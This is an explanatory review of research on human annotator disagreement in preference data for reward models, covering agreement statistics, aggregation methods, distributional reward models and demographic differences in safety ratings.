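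The real annotators were clearly not labeling at random, since their kappa was 0.489 before filtering and the limit on spread removed only 10% of pairs. The kappa of 0.878 after filtering is not evidence of this.

The filtered figure describes how closely the remaining annotations match, which is useful to someone training on exactly those pairs. The 0.489 figure is a better guide to how another annotator would label a new pair. It is also the figure to use when comparing annotation teams or guidelines, because a team could raise its filtered score by discarding more data.

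### Agreement after better instructions

Clearer instructions can raise agreement without removing any data. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) presents a benchmark for preference models that judge responses about images. Three expert annotators marked each response as correct or incorrect and compared it with another. In pilot rounds, some annotators marked responses down over points that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

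The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. The new instructions explained what counted as a serious error of vision, reasoning or knowledge, and told annotators to count a very generic answer, such as "this is a photo of a person", as inadequate even though it contains nothing false. The share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75. For comparisons, the rate of "non-disagreement" rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

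Unanimity among three people is a stricter measure than agreement between two, because when three people split on a yes-or-no label, one of the three pairs still agrees. Unanimity rates of 61% and 75% therefore correspond to pairwise agreement of 74% and 83%. Assuming correct and incorrect labels were equally common, kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.67.

But an instruction to ignore minor errors could also make "correct" a more common label, and this alone would raise raw agreement. If the share of "correct" labels rose from 50% to 80%, kappa would have stayed at 0.48. The instruction to count omissions tends to make "correct" less common, so a shift that large may be unlikely, but raw agreement rates can't rule it out. The annotators may also have improved with practice over several pilot rounds.

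The rewritten instructions also changed what the label means. A response with a dozen small errors may now count as correct. That suits a benchmark that needs clear right answers, but a developer who wants an assistant to avoid small errors would need another label for them. Higher agreement shows that annotators apply a definition more consistently, but the definition may still be poor.

### A kappa is not a percentage

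A common mistake is to compare a kappa for one labeling scheme with raw agreement for another. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this when it argues that binary labels are more consistent than multi-level ratings for training preference models on generated videos. It cites a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1 in one trial of VideoScore, which used a multi-level scale, and agreement of about 89% in VisionReward, which used yes-or-no checklists.

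The figures of 0.1 and 0.89 are not directly comparable, because the first is a Fleiss' kappa and the second is raw agreement. Raw agreement of 89% on a binary label gives a kappa of 0.78 if both labels are equally common, but only 0.02 if each annotator gives the more common label 94% of the time. VisionReward's kappa could therefore also be below 0.1. Fleiss' kappa is also a harsh measure for a multi-level scale, since it counts a 3 against a 4 as complete disagreement. The projects also used different videos, questions and annotators, so even comparing two kappas would not isolate the effect of the scale.

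Lian and colleagues' own experiment is much better, because it uses the same five annotators and the same statistics for both formats:

| Format | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for one video | 77.3% | 0.493 | 0.494 |
| Comparison of two videos | 54.7% | 0.349 | 0.352 |

Annotators agreed more on the pass-or-fail labels than on the comparisons by every measure, but the gap of nearly 23 percentage points in raw agreement exaggerates the difference. If the raw figures are averages over pairs of annotators, as Fleiss' kappa requires, chance agreement was about 55% for pass-or-fail labels and 30% for comparisons. Chance agreement can be as low as 30% only with at least four possible labels, so the comparisons must have had more options than "A is better" and "B is better". The difference in kappa, 0.14, is a fairer measure, though the number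 of options affects it too.

The sample was also small, with roughly 75 single videos and 60 pairs, judging by the gaps between alpha and Fleiss' kappa in the table. The two measures differ only by a correction that shrinks as the number of labels grows. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that these annotators found a pass-or-fail question easier to answer consistently than a comparison. It doesn't test the claim about multi-level ratings, because no annotator rated a video on a multi-level scale.

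## Training on disagreement instead of averaging it away

When annotators disagree about a response, most developers train the preference model on the majority label or the mean, or they drop the response. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) also describes a slower method called harmonization, in which annotators discuss each dispute or an extra annotator breaks the tie.

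Suppose five annotators grade two responses as unhelpful (−1), neutral (0) or helpful (1):

| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 3 helpful, 2 unhelpful | 1 helpful, 4 neutral |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean, rounded to a level | Neutral | Neutral |
| Majority | Helpful | Neutral |
| Kept only if four or more agree | Dropped | Neutral |
| Shares (unhelpful / neutral / helpful) | 40 / 0 / 60% | 0 / 80 / 20% |

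The rounded mean for response X is neutral, a label that no annotator chose. The majority label is one that annotators did choose, but it treats X as if all five had found it helpful. It also depends heavily on who is on the panel. If 60% of all possible annotators would call X helpful and the rest unhelpful, a majority of a new panel of five would call it unhelpful 32% of the time. Keeping the shares, as the six-category scheme does, avoids both problems.

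Ali and colleagues compared five methods using the toxicity ratings they had collected. Each of their 1,761 responses had about three ratings, and raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses. The table shows the estimated effect of each method on the trained models' toxicity, next to the number of labels it leaves:

| Method | Labels left | Effect on toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
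| Mean, rounded to a level | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | At most 1,761 | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings, which also removes disagreement, worked almost as well. Averaging also beat using only the first rater's rating, with the same number of labels, probably because individual errors averaged out. The unanimous set was so small that its poor result is hard to interpret. The experiment gives good reason to avoid majority votes, but is weaker evidence for training on disagreement itself.

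### What annotators disagreed about

Public datasets often contain only aggregated labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) restored the individual annotations for two datasets with their creators' help. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 response pairs, rating one response slightly or significantly better or declaring a tie. For HelpSteer2, the researchers used the helpfulness ratings, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Their version of HelpSteer2 had about 12,000 pairs, 2,000 more than the public version, which leaves out pairs with high disagreement.

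They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

HelpSteer2 had fewer diverging pairs, but a larger share of them involved strong disagreement. In well over half, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

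To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their own agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A dispute can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
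| Unclear prompt | Does "pretend you are a postgresql server" ask for a description or a role-play? | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
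| Ability | Declining a garbled sum or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, since factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts played a part in more than 75% of disputes. That is plausible, but their list of causes could hardly have led to a different conclusion. It has no category for careless annotation, and its "errors" category covers only mistakes in the responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a dispute caused by a random click could easily be classified under "length". Labelling a sample of undisputed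 pairs for the same differences would show how much more common they are in disputes.

Disagreements involving refusals are harder to attribute to carelessness. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and in a fifth of its disagreements both responses were refusals. One annotator may prefer a refusal that corrects the user's premise, and another may find it preachy.

AI graders can hide such disputes. On diverging pairs from the harmlessness prompts where one response complied and the other refused, an AI judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both responses were refusals, the judge preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time, and it rejected one that plainly said it could not comply 71% of the time. A developer who replaced the human labels with the judge's would get a consistent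 preference on questions that had divided people.

### How standard preference models score disputed pairs

A useful preference model would give two responses very different scores when annotators agree on which is better and similar scores when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained some versions of Llama 3 8B on the reduced labels and others on every individual annotation, then tested each version on 500 new pairs.

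A model trained on HelpSteer2's reduced ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart in pairs where annotators agreed. The average gap was 1.34 points (85% of that) in strongly disputed pairs, but only 0.86 in pairs that most annotators called a tie.

Training on every annotation made the models less confident on both agreed and disputed pairs. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model assigned its favoured response in agreed pairs an average probability of 0.67, down from 0.79. But its scores still didn't separate disputed pairs from agreed ones.

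The Bradley–Terry loss should produce a gap near zero when annotators split evenly, but the test pairs are new, so the model has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree. Even if it does, a small gap can mean either that everyone finds the responses equal or that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

### Learning a mean and a spread

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to predict two numbers for each response, a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much the reward varies between annotators. The difference between two responses' rewards then follows a normal distribution:

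$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for annotators' tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, its value depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

Fixed thresholds turn the difference into a label. Between −0.5 and 0.5 it is a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference for A, and above 1.5 a significant one, with the same steps on B's side. (This resembles the ordered-logit model, but the thresholds are fixed and the spread depends on the responses.) If two responses have equal means, the spread of the difference determines which labels the model expects:

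| Label | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |

A Bradley–Terry model would predict 50% in both cases.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the annotators' labels and the model's prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} q_\ell \log\frac{q_\ell}{p_\ell}$$

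Here $q_\ell$ is the share of annotators who chose label $\ell$, and $p_\ell$ is the predicted share. Say two annotators find A significantly better and two find B significantly better. The loss is 5.91 with the narrow spread and 0.79 with the wide one, so training widens the spread without moving either mean. (In practice, the researchers add a small constant to each predicted probability, which limits very large losses.)

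They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict the share of annotators who would give each rating from 1 to 5. It resembles the six-category model, but it learns from real annotators instead of simulated ones.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to test whether these models recognize disputes. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen, strongly disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the ordinary models, the researchers treated a smaller gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of dispute. For the mean-and-spread model, they looked for a small gap combined with large spreads, and for the classifier, a high probability of 1s and 5s.

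| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, reduced labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every annotation | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier over ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The best new model on each dataset improved AUROC by 0.16. On MultiPref, this was the mean-and-spread model, which lost no accuracy at predicting which response annotators preferred. On HelpSteer2, it was the classifier, which lost about two percentage points of accuracy.

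Part of the gain comes from a poor baseline. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ordinary models' gaps were slightly larger for disputed pairs, so treating larger gaps as the sign of disagreement would raise 0.438 to 0.562. The classifier's advantage on MultiPref would then be only about 0.05, roughly the uncertainty from such a small test, though its advantage on HelpSteer2 would still be about 0.13. An AUROC of 0.65 is too low for the classifier to replace several annotators, but it could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more annotators.

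A learned spread can also be hard to interpret. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that the spread can't be determined from comparisons alone if they record only which response won. For example, the first response has a 76% chance of winning when the means are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 1, but also when the means are 20 and 10 and both spreads are 10. Zhang and colleagues' fixed thresholds rule out this rescaling because the larger differences would change the predicted labels from slight to significant.

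Fang and colleagues instead add coarse ratings of bad, normal or good. Two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, separate the three levels. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal-distribution scores for the shares of ratings above each threshold, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of ratings are normal or better and 16% are good, the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If those shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

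On MultiPref, these ratings raised a small model's RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. However, they came from other AI models, with one verdict per response, so they contain no disagreement between people. The improvement may simply come from the stronger models' extra guidance.

The same study has a cleaner test, which trains ordinary Bradley–Terry models on either majority labels or the share of annotators who preferred each response. On RewardBench, where one response is supposed to be clearly better, majority labels gave higher accuracy with MultiPref (75.9% vs. 71.7%) and lower accuracy with HelpSteer3 (77.7% vs. 79.4%). On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, shares gave slightly higher accuracy with both datasets. Shares also gave better probabilities. With MultiPref, the average squared error (the Brier score) was 0.236 for shares and 0.295 for majority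 labels. The majority-trained model was so overconfident that its error was higher than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always predicting 50%.

### How safety ratings vary with raters' backgrounds

Different groups of people may disagree about what is harmful. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes more than 2.5 million safety ratings that almost 300 people gave to chatbot conversations, along with details of the raters' backgrounds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) discusses one conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

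Most differences are smaller than that one. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts of middling to fairly high harm. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But all the demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

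Raters in Ali and colleagues' data also disagreed with others in their own group. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within each group of women, men, liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters. A developer therefore can't assume that a few people from a group will represent its views.

In the PluriHarms study, GPT-5 predicted a person's ratings more accurately when given 100 of that person's other ratings than when given average ratings, with an average error of 19.5 points instead of 25.6. Some of that improvement may come from learning how the person uses the scale rather than what they value.

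### Noise to remove or information to keep

Some labels are wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two preference models to check comparisons, and reversed a label when the models scored the other response higher. In a sample, people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels and 86% of those left unchanged. Treating every original label as a legitimate point of view would have kept many mistakes in the training data.

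Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't reflect any view. They cite a 1964 study of public opinion in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Annotators may likewise invent an answer because the form requires one. In an analysis that included the PluriHarms ratings, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. The result therefore depends heavily on whose ratings are kept, but those ratings aren't necessarily right.

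Removing noisy labels risks removing unusual opinions too, because they look the same as mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels in public datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%. If 40% of people really prefer the less popular response, a filter designed around one right answer will count their labels as noise.

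Asking the same annotators again is a better test. Those who reverse their answers probably had no firm preference, while those who repeat them probably do disagree with the others. But the test can't show whether they disagree because they define "helpful" differently, for example if one person takes it to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to identify causes without asking anyone again. They learned a short set of rules from each rater's labels for 350 DICES conversations, such as "unsafe if the chatbot changes the subject after a false claim", and compared them with rules learned from experts' labels. Three kinds of disagreement called for different remedies:

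| What raters did | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a safe reply unsafe because the user's message was harmful | Misunderstood the task | Clearer instructions and better checks |
| Marked a reply unsafe because it changed the subject instead of objecting | Unclear policy | A decision about whether changing the subject is enough |
| Differed by age group over a kind reply to someone who believed the Earth was flat | Perhaps different values | Discussion of whose view should count |

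Training on all of these disagreements would teach the preference model to reproduce misunderstandings along with real differences of opinion, while a majority vote would hide all three. As Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, the boundaries are blurry because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Differences between groups also need caution, because a rule that sets one group apart may rest on very few of the 350 conversations.

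Kraus and Kroll argue that whether disagreement is noise depends on the task. It is noise when people count how often a name appears in a document, but when they judge whether a remark is sexist, it depends partly on their experiences and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll warn against forcing agreement on subjective tasks with ever more detailed rules. In one study of television violence, raters agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

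That seems the most sensible position, provided developers apply it to each label and not to a whole dataset. For example, a medical answer can contain both a wrong dose, which annotators should correct, and a warning whose tone they reasonably disagree about.

### What a developer still has to decide

A developer who could predict perfectly how people will disagree would still have to decide whose judgements count. Suppose a panel had only Black and White raters, who judged the lynching conversation as the DICES raters did. The majority label would then depend on the mix of raters. If more than about 41% of the raters were Black, a majority would call the conversation unsafe. If there were one Black rater for every six White raters, only about 41% of the panel would call it unsafe, so the majority vote would not label it unsafe.

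The developer also has to decide how many objections are enough to reject a response. Fang and colleagues convert a mean and a spread into a single reward by choosing a quantile. Suppose one response has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 1, and another has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2. At the median, the first response scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0. At the tenth percentile, which gives more weight to people who dislike a response, the second scores higher, 0.74 to −0.08. In their tests, lower quantiles led to responses that another preference model rated higher. But if the spread covers overall quality, this rule penalizes a dispute about length as much as one about harm. Separate distributions for helpfulness and harm would avoid this problem.

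Giving every objection a veto isn't neutral either. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules from underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority. The rules can only mark a response unsafe, so each added group can make the standard stricter. People who think the assistant already refuses too much would have no way to influence the standard.

Personal settings can resolve many disputes over length, format and complexity, because the user is most affected. They work less well for disputes over harm to others. Someone who wants to get past a neighbour's lock shouldn't be able to choose how much the neighbour's safety counts, so the developer needs one policy for such requests, even if annotators never agree on it.
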